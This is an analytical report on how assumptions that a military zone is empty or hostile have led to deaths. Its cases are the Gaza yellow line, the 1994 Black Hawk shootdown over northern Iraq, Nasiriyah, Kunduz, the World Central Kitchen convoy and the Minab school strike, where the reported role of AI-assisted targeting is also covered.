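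In April 2025, Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, published *The Perimeter*, a report on another strip, roughly a kilometre deep, along Gaza's border with Israel. Soldiers described levelling its buildings and farmland. Several said they had orders to shoot men who entered, while some units fired warning shots at women and children. One soldier, asked how Palestinians knew where the strip began, said enough of them had been killed or wounded crossing the line. The military has said it seeks to protect Israeli towns near the border, does not aim to harm civilians and follows international law.

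Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and a campaign group or newspaper chose whom to quote. However, they served in different units at different times and gave similar accounts. This is good evidence that some units worked this way, but not enough to show whether it was policy across the army.

### The yellow line after the October 2025 ceasefire

Under the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli forces withdrew to the "yellow line", which runs between 1.5 and 6.5 kilometres inside Gaza's eastern border (Xinhua, *Israel announces completion of Yellow Line barrier in southern Gaza*, 2026). Israeli troops hold the land east of the line, and Palestinians may live and move about west of it. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, announced that month that troops would fire on anyone who tried to cross. The assumption behind the zone had changed from "everyone has left" to "anyone who comes close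 knows where the line is and intends to cross it".

The military marked the line with spaced yellow concrete blocks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Raises Alarm over Israel's Killings of Gazans Near Armistice Line* (2026). Someone walking through rubble between two blocks has to guess where the line runs.

The blocks have also moved. In June 2026 the UN's humanitarian office said that troops had expanded the restricted area several times by placing new blocks. Xinhua's *Israeli attacks, "Yellow Line" expansion force Gazans to flee homes* (2026) reports that new blocks in eastern Gaza City drove out dozens of families that month, many of whom left without their tents or belongings. In late July, residents and Hamas officials named at least five places where the line had advanced within days.

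Israeli journalists Ben Kimon and Halabi (2026) describe the same movement in *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say*, citing Palestinian reports from October 2026 that put the latest advance at dozens of metres. Their article puts Israeli control at about 64 per cent of Gaza. *Gaza ethnic cleansing concerns rise with expanding Israeli occupation* (deHahn, 2026) gives the figure at the start of the ceasefire as 53 per cent. The difference is around 40 square kilometres in a territory of about 365.

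deHahn reports that the share has already reached 70 per cent and attributes this to the UN human rights office. But in the UN's own news report, carried as Global Issues' *UN rights office warns of deepening displacement ‘nightmare’ in Gaza* (2026), 70 per cent is what Israel has said it is aiming for. The lower figure, 64 per cent, is the better guide to how things stood that October.

Israeli defence officials told Ben Kimon and Halabi that moving the line forward gives troops better control of places where Hamas is regrouping or preparing attacks. Because the border defences failed on 7 October 2023, they want to meet an attack inside Gaza, before it reaches Israeli towns. An officer on the line, whom the Israeli news site ynet identified only as Lieutenant Colonel G., told Green Shaulov (2026), in *'Hamas is still working. They are entrenching themselves'*, that his task was to protect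 "the civilians, not the yellow line", presumably meaning civilians in Israel. This is a serious military reason for holding ground, but it does not explain how a Palestinian family is supposed to learn that the line has passed its tent.

In Vietnam and Lebanon, civilians were in a zone because they had not left it. Near the yellow line, the boundary of the restricted area can move overnight, so a family that went to sleep outside it may wake up beside it or inside it.

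The UN human rights office had verified 453 killings of Palestinians between the start of the ceasefire and 5 February 2026. Of these, 152 were near the yellow line: 102 men, 15 women, 24 boys and 11 girls, according to Al-Monitor's *UN raises alarm over Israel's killings of Gazans near armistice line* (2026). The office said the pattern raised serious concerns that troops were shooting civilians merely for approaching the line, which would be unlawful killing and a war crime. By October 2026 it had concluded that Israeli forces "appear to treat the yellow line as a kill zone". The Israeli military says its fire near the line is meant to stop militant threats.

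In a later joint statement, the UN and aid groups reported at least 196 verified deaths near deployed Israeli forces over almost six months (ABC Color, *ONU*, 2026). James Elder of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, blamed child deaths on the moving boundaries and a lack of accountability. He told UN News (2026) that a person could be shot for sneezing near the Orange Line, another boundary Israel has set.

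In November 2025 an Israeli drone killed two young brothers near Khan Younis. Their family said the boys had been gathering firewood. The military said it had struck two suspects who crossed the yellow line, behaved suspiciously and approached troops in a way that posed an immediate threat. It listed the crossing first and did not mention the boys' ages.

Most of the killings since the ceasefire, however, have happened far from the yellow line. By 21 January 2026, the UN had recorded at least 216 deaths in attacks far from the line, mainly on shelters and homes (ReliefWeb, 2026). In the week of 13 to 20 July, 34 of at least 57 people killed were far from it, according to UN Palestine's *Israeli attacks on Gaza intensify amid surge of West Bank settler violence*. The UN's count of Palestinians killed in Gaza since the ceasefire had reached 1,076 by mid-October, according to WAFA's *UN documents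 killings of 1,076 Palestinians in Gaza since ceasefire last October* (2026). A clearer, fixed line might have prevented some of the shootings beside it, but it would not have protected the people killed by air strikes on shelters kilometres away.

On 1 December 2026 the Israeli military announced that it had finished a barrier, a ditch and an earth bank, along the southern part of the line. It said its troops were deployed in accordance with the ceasefire agreement and would keep removing immediate threats. A continuous ditch is much easier to see than a row of blocks, so the barrier may reduce accidental crossings in the south, as long as troops do not start shooting people on the near side. In the north the military was still strengthening its defences.

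The Jerusalem Post's *IDF fortifies Gaza's Yellow Line with new defensive barrier* reports that Israel's security cabinet had meanwhile approved the entry of an international stabilisation force. The Board of Peace is the body behind that force, and its representative, Nickolay Mladenov, told the UN Security Council that Hamas must disarm and that Israel must halt the "unnecessary use of force".

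### The legal status of people who stay

Civilians who remain after a warning are still civilians. Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Staying at home or returning for belongings does not count as taking part. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, but both accept the ban on attacking civilians as customary law, which binds every state.

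Article 57 of the same protocol requires an attacker to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The article puts no duty on civilians, and an attacker who has given a warning must still do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Article 50 adds that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. The American Defense Department long disputed that rule, but in 2023 it revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise.

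Simons applies the law to Vietnam and finds two violations in the free-fire zone. Attacking anyone who remains breaks the ban on direct attacks against civilians, because an army cannot shift the burden to civilians by declaring an area free of them. Firing into the area without choosing among targets breaks the separate ban on indiscriminate attacks. The protocol came after that war, but Gary Solis, a former Marine prosecutor, told the Toledo Blade that under the law of the time, too, a free-fire zone did not entitle soldiers to shoot whoever they ran into.

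A warning can still matter legally, because if most civilians have left, a commander can expect less civilian harm when judging whether an attack would be excessive. But the commander needs information that they have left, and the leaflet drop shows only that they were told to leave.

### How a prediction becomes a rule for classifying people

A prediction that civilians will leave the zone, even if nearly right, does not justify a rule that anyone still there is hostile. The prediction is about a population, but the rule is used to judge individual people.

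Suppose 5,000 villagers and 100 fighters live in a valley. The army drops leaflets, and 95 per cent of the villagers leave, which would be a very successful evacuation. All the fighters stay. The valley now holds 250 villagers and 100 fighters, so a soldier who treats everyone there as an enemy is wrong about 71 per cent of them. If 98 per cent of the villagers leave, the soldier is still wrong about half. If half the fighters leave with the villagers, the soldier is wrong more often.

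The people who stay are disproportionately those who cannot walk, cannot read the leaflet, cannot pay for a car or have someone to look after. Soldiers have tended to treat staying as a choice that shows loyalty to the enemy. Teeters reasoned this way about the Song Ve Valley, and so did Ramon on the radio about southern Lebanon.

Once the rule is in use, soldiers have less reason to look for evidence that it is wrong. An artillery crew firing unobserved into a strike zone does not see whom it hits. At Qana, the belief that villagers had gone made signs of life in a house look suspicious. When a unit reports everyone it shoots in a zone as an enemy, its figures seem to confirm that only enemies were there. A reserve officer told Haaretz in March 2024 that, in practice, a terrorist was anyone the army had killed in the areas where it was fighting. The Netzarim figures became known only because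 someone compared the reported dead with a list of names. A unit can make that check after the shooting, but by then it is too late to protect the people who were shot.

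## Why have forces fired on their own side inside agreed zones?

Friendly units have protection the villagers of the Song Ve Valley lacked. They carry radios and electronic identification, their headquarters can put their movements into the day's orders, and controllers are on duty to track them. American aircraft still attacked American forces in northern Iraq in 1994 and at Nasiriyah in 2003. Both times, the person who fired or cleared the attack believed no friendly forces were in the area.

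### Northern Iraq, 14 April 1994: the sweep rule and its exception

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and its allies began Operation Provide Comfort, which banned Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel to protect the Kurds who lived there. Unlike a kill box, a no-fly zone bans flight but does not by itself permit attacks, and commanders had written the rules of engagement for this one to slow pilots down. But each day, fighters searched the zone by radar for hostile aircraft before any other allied aircraft could enter, so a pilot on that first sweep expected that anything already flying inside was not friendly.

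On 14 April 1994, two U.S. Air Force F-15 fighters on the first sweep shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board, including American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. An Air Force board took testimony from 137 witnesses. Its main conclusion was that a chain of failures ended with the pilots mistaking the helicopters for Iraqi ones. Congress later asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to review the board's work. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) corrected the board on several points but found nothing that would have changed that conclusion.

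The helicopters had entered the zone an hour before the fighters. This broke the sweep rule as the fighter pilots knew it, but it was routine for the Black Hawk crews. They flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the border where the Army had its coordination centre, that commanders had made an official exception for them, according to *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey, 2002). Nobody told the fighter pilots about the exception, so whenever the helicopters flew early, the pilots wrongly assumed that no friendly aircraft had entered before them.

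The daily air tasking order gave pilots each aircraft's flying times and identification codes, but the entry for the helicopters read only "as required", because their trips depended on what the Army needed that day. The Army sent the air headquarters a weekly schedule, but it was too incomplete to plan from. The Army's daily updates came too late for the next day's order, and there was no procedure for passing them on. Helicopter crews reported their flights by radio to controllers aboard an AWACS, a large radar aircraft circling over Turkey, and the controllers were supposed to tell the fighter pilots.

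One F-16 squadron had found a way around this. Its jets sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters, so its leader went out of his way to get the Army's flight times. The F-15s did not fly such missions, and their leader made no similar effort. Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, who commanded the task force, checked the arrangements in person only where they worked. He flew with the F-16s, saw the helicopter times at their briefings, and assumed that every squadron had them. He also rode in the helicopters regularly and got the impression that the AWACS was following them well.

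### Two frequencies and two codes

The Black Hawk crews used the radio frequency for aircraft on their way to the zone, but the fighters switched to another once inside. Retuning the helicopters' radios would not have solved the problem, because the F-15s' new radios had an anti-jamming mode that the Army's radios could not receive. The fighters' orders listed several types of aircraft for which pilots should turn this mode off, but the Black Hawk was not among them. Pilkington testified that his staff had presented keeping the helicopters on the en route frequency as a safety measure, because the radios were incompatible. This kept the helicopters in touch with a controller but left them unable to hear the fighters.

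Helicopter pilots testified that in October 1993, six months before the shootdown, they had complained that fighters kept locking radar onto them and had urgently asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. They got new radios after the shootdown.

One identification code also changed at the zone's boundary. A military aircraft carries a transponder, which answers an electronic query with a code. In the general mode, called Mode I, aircraft were to answer with 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it. The two Black Hawks were still using 42 inside the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had told them it was wrong. Mode IV, an encrypted mode, was supposed to work everywhere.

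### The last hour

Tapes from the AWACS and the testimony of its crew make it possible to follow the events closely.

| Local time | Helicopters and fighters | Aboard the AWACS |
|---|---|---|
| 09:21 | The Black Hawks report that they are entering the zone, and soon land at Zakhu | The controller for aircraft en route labels them as friendly helicopters |
| 09:54 | They take off for Irbil, deep inside the zone, and report their destination | The same controller acknowledges and starts tracking them again |
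| 10:12 | They fly into mountains | Their signals fade. A surveillance officer puts an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about them, and it disappears after a minute without an answer |
| 10:15 | The lead F-15 pilot asks whether there is any news for him | The officer who represents the air commander on board has none |
| 10:20 | The F-15s enter the zone | The controller for the zone takes their report |
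| 10:21 | | The controllers remove the helicopter symbols from their screens |
| 10:22 | The lead pilot reports a low, slow contact 40 miles away | A controller replies that he sees nothing there |
| 10:23 to 10:28 | The lead pilot reports the contact again | Friendly signals from the helicopters come and go for three minutes, then stay on for two. A controller says that he now has a contact too, but not that it may be friendly |
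| 10:28 | Both pilots fly past to look. The leader calls out two "Hinds", a Russian type that Iraq flew, and then announces an attack | The zone controller asks the senior director whether he is listening. He is, but gives no instruction |
| 10:30 | Each F-15 fires one missile and destroys one helicopter | The fighters and helicopters are now too close together on the screens to tell apart |

The lead pilot queried the helicopters electronically several times. He got no answer in Mode I and a friendly answer in Mode IV that lasted only about a second. He later attributed this to a system fault. The president of the Air Force board blamed the missing Mode I answer on the helicopters' wrong code, but GAO reported an Air Force analysis showing that, at some of the settings the pilot described, his screen should have shown any Mode I answer, whatever the code. Leveson and colleagues mistakenly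 apply this correction to Mode IV. Neither the board nor GAO could explain the Mode IV result.

The only positive signal the pilot received indicated that the aircraft were friendly, and he discounted it. Looking at them did not help much, because his pass gave him three or four seconds and his wingman had two or three. The board found that the pilots were unlikely to have seen the American markings at their speed, height and distance. The helicopters carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds, and none of the Black Hawk pictures in the pilots' training showed these tanks. The Army had also taken those pictures from the ground, while fighter pilots see helicopters from above.

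The lead pilot told GAO he had seen no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour. He assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. Like the people in the house at Qana, the helicopters looked hostile just because they were in a place that should have been empty.

He then asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", which the leader took as agreement. The wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. Pilots had instructions to keep radio calls short, so it would have gone against habit for the leader to ask the wingman what he meant. Joan Piper, whose daughter died in one of the helicopters, writes that fighter schools have since used these calls to teach how not to talk during an intercept.

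The pilots also skipped a step that could have slowed the attack. The zone's orders required them to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the air commander's representative on the AWACS, who had authority to stop them. A week earlier, another officer in that post had called F-15 pilots off an Iraqi aircraft. They ignored him at first and complained afterwards, and the director of operations had to remind their squadron that the representative's decisions were final. On 14 April the pilots talked to the controllers but did not contact the representative about the helicopters. He knew about the intercept, suspected an Iraqi trap and expected the pilots to ask for guidance. He testified that the speed of the attack surprised him.

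There was no military reason for that speed. The officer directing the mission from the ground said the fighters could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could have left the zone. Pilkington thought rivalry had played a part. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous shootdown, and two F-16s were due to arrive ten to fifteen minutes after the F-15s. GAO was cautious about whether a direct call to the representative would have changed the outcome. That caution seems right, because he had not stepped in when he heard about the intercept.

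### Controllers with part of the picture

The AWACS crew knew more than the pilots, but no member of the crew combined the information. The en route controller knew that the helicopters had left Zakhu for a place code-named Lima, but he did not know that Lima meant Irbil, and he did not look it up. He thought they were still near the border. The zone controller was responsible for the F-15s, and nobody had handed the helicopters over to him.

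Crews had stopped handing helicopters over from one controller to another because a Black Hawk normally spent only a few minutes just inside the border before leaving, and a handover would have meant two transfers in that time. This made sense while the helicopters stayed near Zakhu. On 14 April they flew much further, and the usual arrangement left them with a controller who was not watching that area.

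The senior director later gave two reasons for removing the helicopter symbols. The crew believed the helicopters had landed, and he did not want to send a position that might be wrong to commanders on the ground, who received the same picture. His second concern was reasonable, because a symbol drifting across the map on old data can mislead people. But with the symbols gone, anyone looking at the screen would conclude that nothing was there. A symbol marked "last seen 10:12, position unknown" would have been accurate, and it would have given the controllers something to ask about when the fighters reported a slow contact ten minutes later.

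The crew also disagreed about who was responsible for watching for unknown aircraft. Surveillance staff said they covered only the area south of the 36th parallel, while the other controllers said surveillance handled unknown aircraft everywhere. Air Force regulations supported the other controllers. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported when the board published its findings that the crew wrongly believed it was not responsible for monitoring helicopter flights at all.

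It was the crew's first day working together. They had done only one of the two required simulator sessions, some members had missed it, and its material left Black Hawks off the list of friendly aircraft. The mission crew commander had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified under Air Force rules. Commanders knew new crews would be unfamiliar with local practice, so they sent experienced staff along to help. One was on a break in the galley at the time, and another was asleep at the back of the aircraft.

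An Air Force official later counted more than 130 mistakes. The Air Force court-martialled only the senior director, and the court acquitted him. Several other officers, including both pilots, received letters of reprimand or milder rebukes.

### Practical drift, and a disagreement about causes

Scott Snook, an Army officer who had himself been hit by friendly fire, wrote the best-known explanation of the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He attributes it to "practical drift", which his publisher defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends on every other. On most days the units hardly affect one another, so each finds its own easier way of working without causing harm. When they do depend on one another, each unit expects the others to be following the written rules, although it has long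 since stopped following some of them itself.

This fits the handovers very well and also explains why nobody worried. By April 1994 Provide Comfort had flown for more than a thousand days, and over 50,000 hours, without a major accident. Each day without an accident made the shortcuts look safer, although helicopters staying near the border may have done more to prevent accidents than anything the controllers did.

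Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies system safety, accepts that practice drifted, but she and her colleagues treat an accident as a failure of control. They list the conditions that must hold for the operation to be safe, such as that fighter pilots must know who is in the zone. Then they go up the chain of command and ask, at each level, who was supposed to maintain each condition, what that person believed, and what feedback that person received.

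Leveson and colleagues find failures at the top of the command that had little to do with anyone's habits in the air. When the mission changed in September 1991, commanders reorganized the task force and abolished the post that had linked the Army's coordination centre to the air headquarters. They did not replace it or update the operations plan. By April 1994 nobody from the helicopter unit had attended the weekly air scheduling meeting for three or four months. Leveson and colleagues call this "asynchronous evolution", in which one part of a system changes while the parts that depend on it stay the same.

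The two accounts also differ over particular facts. Snook partly blames the missing handover on a broken computer terminal that forced the two controllers to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews did not hand over helicopters even when the controllers sat side by side. Snook attributes the pilots' quick attack to reactions drilled into them in training, but Leveson and colleagues think the motive cannot be known, because the pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide and changed their accounts within days.

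The disagreement matters most for the sweep rule. If the helicopter crews had drifted away from it, a commander could have told them to obey it again. But if the exception was official, as Leveson and colleagues say, the crews were following instructions, and the remedy was to tell the fighter pilots about the exception, not to discipline the crews more strictly. The evidence favours Leveson on the sweep rule and Snook on the handovers, where no written procedure for helicopters existed and crews made up their own.

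They also differ on whether such accidents can be prevented. Snook concludes that ordinary people behaving in ordinary ways produced the disaster, which suggests that it could happen again in any similar organization. Leveson's school is more confident about prevention. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper that takes the same engineering approach, concedes that nobody can predict every accident in a complex system but argues that studying the hazards thoroughly can prevent whole classes of them. However, such an analysis is easier after the event. With 130 mistakes to choose from, an analyst can find a missing control for each one without knowing which control would have saved the helicopters.

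The fixes are some evidence for Leveson's view, because they were mostly simple. Commanders began making changes within a day. They put the helicopters' flight times in the air tasking order, tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters, and required every aircraft to have its Mode IV signal checked, and the result confirmed by voice, before entering the zone. They gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades. Apart from the radios, the task force could have done all of this a week earlier.

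### Nasiriyah, 23 March 2003: an advance that outran the picture

During a battle at Nasiriyah, in southern Iraq, a Marine air controller created something close to a zone by radio. No headquarters had published a zone there like the one over the Kurdish north. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, investigated the attack and released its findings in March 2004.

The 1st Battalion of the 2nd Marine Regiment had orders to seize two bridges on the eastern side of the city, one over the Euphrates and one further north over the Saddam Canal. Company B was to cross the Euphrates first, go east around the buildings and head for the canal, with Company C behind it. Iraqi forces had ambushed an Army supply convoy that strayed into the city that morning, and the Marines were fighting sooner and harder than they had expected.

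Company B's vehicles sank into mud east of the city. Company C instead drove straight up the main road under heavy fire, crossed the canal and came out on the northern side, ahead of everyone else. The order of march had quickly reversed, while the battalion was struggling to keep its scattered parts in radio contact.

Company B had a forward air controller, an officer who directs aircraft from the ground, but Company C did not. The controller could not see the ground beyond the canal. He and his company commander believed that Company B was still in the lead, as planned, which would have meant that any vehicles north of the canal were Iraqi. When two A-10 attack aircraft of the Pennsylvania Air National Guard became available, the controller cleared them to attack there.

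He used what American forces call Type 3 control, in which the controller clears the pilots to make several attacks within stated limits and leaves the timing to them, without necessarily seeing either the aircraft or the target. The other two types require the controller to clear each attack separately. The ground north of the canal became a small permissive zone for those pilots, and its zone assumption was one officer's belief about the order of march. A standing order required the controller to get higher approval for this kind of clearance, and the investigators found that he had not.

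The A-10s made repeated passes over Company C with bombs, missiles and cannon before the Marines could get the attack stopped.

Eighteen Marines died in the fighting and seventeen were wounded. The investigators attributed eight of the deaths to Iraqi fire. They could not establish what killed the other ten, who had been under Iraqi fire and American air attack in the same place at nearly the same time. Among the wounded, they were certain that American fire had hit one. Iraqi fire had wounded thirteen, and the other three had been in vehicles that took fire from both sides. The A-10s may therefore have killed as many as ten Marines, but the investigation did not establish an exact number.

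### Why nobody checked that the area was still empty

Some of the people involved broke rules. The F-15 pilots did not make a required report, and the controller at Nasiriyah gave a clearance he had no authority to give. But most of the actions that put friendly forces under fire had a good reason in the immediate situation. The helicopter crews had permission to enter early, the AWACS crews had no use for handovers that lasted a few minutes, and Company C took the road that was open. Even the controller at Nasiriyah reasoned correctly from the plan he had.

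In both cases, some people knew about the exception and others assumed there was none. The Black Hawk crews knew they could enter before the sweep, and Company C's Marines knew they were across the canal, but neither group knew that anyone was about to act on the opposite belief. Staff who move the boundary of a kill box know they must tell the other forces. In these cases, the people inside changed while the boundaries stayed the same, so nothing prompted anyone to send a message.

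The F-15s that swept the zone over northern Iraq in 1994 did check it, and they found the helicopters within two minutes. But their task was to find hostile aircraft where they expected no friendly ones, so the pilots took the helicopters as evidence of an intruder when they should also have considered that their expectation might be wrong. At Nasiriyah in 2003, the controller's company commander could confirm only what both men already believed. A useful check had to come from the Army's coordination centre in the first case and from Company C itself in the second.

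Such a check would have been easy in northern Iraq, where the fighters had time to refuel and come back. It would have been harder at Nasiriyah because Marines were under fire, the radios were unreliable and a delay might have let Iraqi vehicles reach the battalion. The controller could still have cleared one attack at a time, on a target that someone on the ground or in the air had positively identified as Iraqi, and withheld the wider permission until he had heard from all three rifle companies.

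## Why have protected places and cleared routes been attacked?

The Black Hawk crews over northern Iraq had permission to be in the zone, but the fighter pilots did not know about that permission. Hospitals, schools and aid convoys depend on a similar exception, a standing order not to attack them, which works only if it reaches whoever is about to fire. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, whose coordinates American forces already had. In 2024 an Israeli drone killed seven aid workers in Gaza who were on a journey the Israeli military had approved. In 2026 an American missile strike destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, whose building had been part of a naval base until about ten years earlier.

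### How an exemption reaches the person who fires

A no-strike list gives the locations of places that the law of war protects, such as hospitals, schools, mosques and embassies. In the American system, each regional command keeps a list for its area, and intelligence analysts supply many of the entries. When staff plan a strike, they compare the target's coordinates with the list. They can also turn an entry into a no-fire area so crews see it on their maps.

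Analysts cannot find every clinic or foresee every aid convoy from satellite images, so aid organizations supply these details through a humanitarian notification system. For a building, they send coordinates and a description. For a journey, they send the route, times and vehicles, and often the passengers' names. In many wars, the UN's humanitarian office collects these notices and forwards them to the armed forces. Elsewhere, organizations deal directly with a military liaison office.

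The liaison office must then inform the headquarters that controls fire in the area, which has to inform its units, and each unit has to tell the people on shift. An organization that gets an acknowledgement from the liaison office knows that the first step has worked, but it usually can't tell whether the others have.

A hospital is legally protected from attack even if no one has been notified of its location. It loses that protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy and, normally, ignores a warning to stop. Sharing its coordinates is meant to help crews that would not otherwise recognize the building.

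### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

Taliban fighters captured Kunduz on 28 September 2015. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, ran a trauma hospital in the city. The hospital was already on the American no-strike list, and on 29 September MSF again sent its coordinates to American and Afghan officials. Early on 3 October, an AC-130 gunship shelled the main hospital building. MSF counted 42 dead: 24 patients, 14 staff and four people caring for relatives.

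U.S. Central Command, which ran American operations in the region, published its investigation in April 2016. Afghan troops had wanted air support against a Taliban-held government intelligence building about 400 metres from the hospital. Central Command's findings and an earlier briefing by General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, show where the exemption failed.

| Stage | What happened |
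|---|---|
| Before take-off | The crew left about an hour early to help troops they thought were under attack. They had no full briefing and did not have the no-strike list |
| On the way | The aircraft's data systems failed, so headquarters could not send the crew messages and the crew could not send back video |
| Over the city | The crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved further out. From there, the correct coordinates led their sensors to an open field. They searched for a building that fitted a spoken description and chose the hospital |
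| On the ground | The American commander who cleared the attack could see neither the hospital nor the intended target |
| One minute before firing | The crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice the match |
| Twelve minutes after firing began | MSF reached an officer at Bagram by telephone. Headquarters and the commander took another 17 minutes to realize what was happening |

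The crew could have corrected the mistake themselves when the gunship returned to its original orbit and the same coordinates led the sensors to the right building. But they trusted the description and kept the hospital as their target.

The failure at Bagram is harder to excuse. Staff there had the coordinates of both the target and the hospital, and needed only to compare them. A minute is not long for a person to search a list, but a computer could have compared the coordinates almost instantly.

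Central Command concluded that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. It found that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war but had not committed a war crime, because they had not meant to attack a hospital. It disciplined 16 people, and none faced criminal charges. MSF replied that the hospital was one of the few buildings in the city with its lights on, and that nobody had been fighting from it. MSF also disputed when the attack ended. Central Command said the firing stopped before 2.37 a.m., but MSF staff were still sending messages asking for it to stop well after that and thought the attack had lasted about an hour.

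### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 1 April 2024

World Central Kitchen is an American charity that cooks and delivers food in disasters and wars. On the evening of 1 April 2024, its staff accompanied lorries of food to a warehouse in Deir al-Balah, in central Gaza. The charity had arranged the journey with the Israeli military's liaison office. Seven of the staff then drove away in three cars. A drone hit the cars one after another in about five minutes and killed all seven.

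Four days later, the Israeli military published its own inquiry, led by the retired general Yoav Har-Even. The strike cell, the officers and drone operators who watched the area and chose what to attack, knew that the lorries were carrying aid. They had also seen a man on top of one lorry fire a weapon. When the cars left the warehouse, a commander assumed that Hamas gunmen had got into them. An operator thought that one passenger was carrying a rifle, but it was probably a bag. The charity's logo was on the cars' roofs, but the drone's camera could not make it out in the dark.

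The cell did not connect the cars with the approved journey. Israeli officers told journalists that those who ordered the strike had not read messages explaining that the aid workers would leave by car. Without that detail, the cell could explain the lorries but not the cars, and the gunman's presence seemed to explain the cars. After he appeared, liaison officers and the charity's headquarters tried to telephone the team. Neither got through, and the cell attacked without hearing from the team.

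The Israeli inquiry called the strike a grave mistake. It blamed misidentification, poor decisions and a breach of standing procedures, and it judged the attacks on the second and third cars a serious violation of orders. The military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three who were more senior. World Central Kitchen acknowledged that Israel had admitted responsibility, but said the military could not credibly investigate its own failure and called for an independent commission. It also said that the three cars had carried no weapons and posed no threat. José Andrés, the charity's founder, said that Israeli forces had hit the convoy systematically, car by car.

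Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, reviewed the inquiry for the Australian government because one of the dead was Australian. He concluded that the cell had not knowingly attacked the charity, though it had ignored its own controls. He also found that armed local guards had travelled with the food lorries, and thought their presence had made the mistake more likely. Guards are a sensible precaution against looters in a starving territory, but a drone operator who has not been told to expect them has to guess who they are.

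Binskin's account supports the Israeli military's account of its intent, but it does not excuse the second and third strikes. The cell carried these out after hitting the first car, with no new evidence that the other cars held fighters.

### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab while parents were coming to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a British group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths before a local prosecutor gave a total of 156 in April.

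The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Public information comes mainly from anonymous officials, satellite images and members of Congress. These sources are much more consistent about the state of the target data than about AI's role.

#### The building and its record

The school was once part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. Using satellite images, The New York Times (2026) found that it was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015 and notes that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

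The Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the American database of possible targets, still listed the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, according to people who briefed The New York Times on the preliminary findings. Officers there used the data to produce the strike coordinates. Each entry in the database has an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that for this entry it was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff. That uncertainty is worrying because each may have expected the other to update the entry.

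At least one analyst noticed the change. In a July 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), 25 senators cited reports that the analyst had written in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst had entered the remark in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Other people reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. An American official confirmed in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

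The system warned its users that some of the data was old. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a July 2026 CNN report by Cohen, cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed warnings about severely outdated intelligence and approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning. A warning doesn't prevent a strike if a commander can dismiss it, and a commander with a thousand targets to approve has a strong reason to do so.

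#### What AI had to do with it

American staff planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. According to The Washington Post, Maven, which ran partly on Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

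In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that Claude did not directly create targets. A former senior defence official thought the building had probably been on a target list for years. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed, and added that reviewers had little reason to doubt the old information if they had nothing else, including older images to compare with new ones.

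By September the account had changed. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says Pentagon investigators found causes that included overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old images. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.

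These accounts are compatible. The record was wrong long before Maven used it, so AI probably did not invent the target. But if staff believed the software was checking the age of the data, they had less reason to check it themselves. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths had often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI could speed up that kind of error.

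#### What remains in dispute

President Trump has said he does not think the United States was responsible, and in July he told Fox News that there might never be a conclusive report. The US military's preliminary findings contradict him, and so does a video, verified by The New York Times, that shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the base beside the school. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

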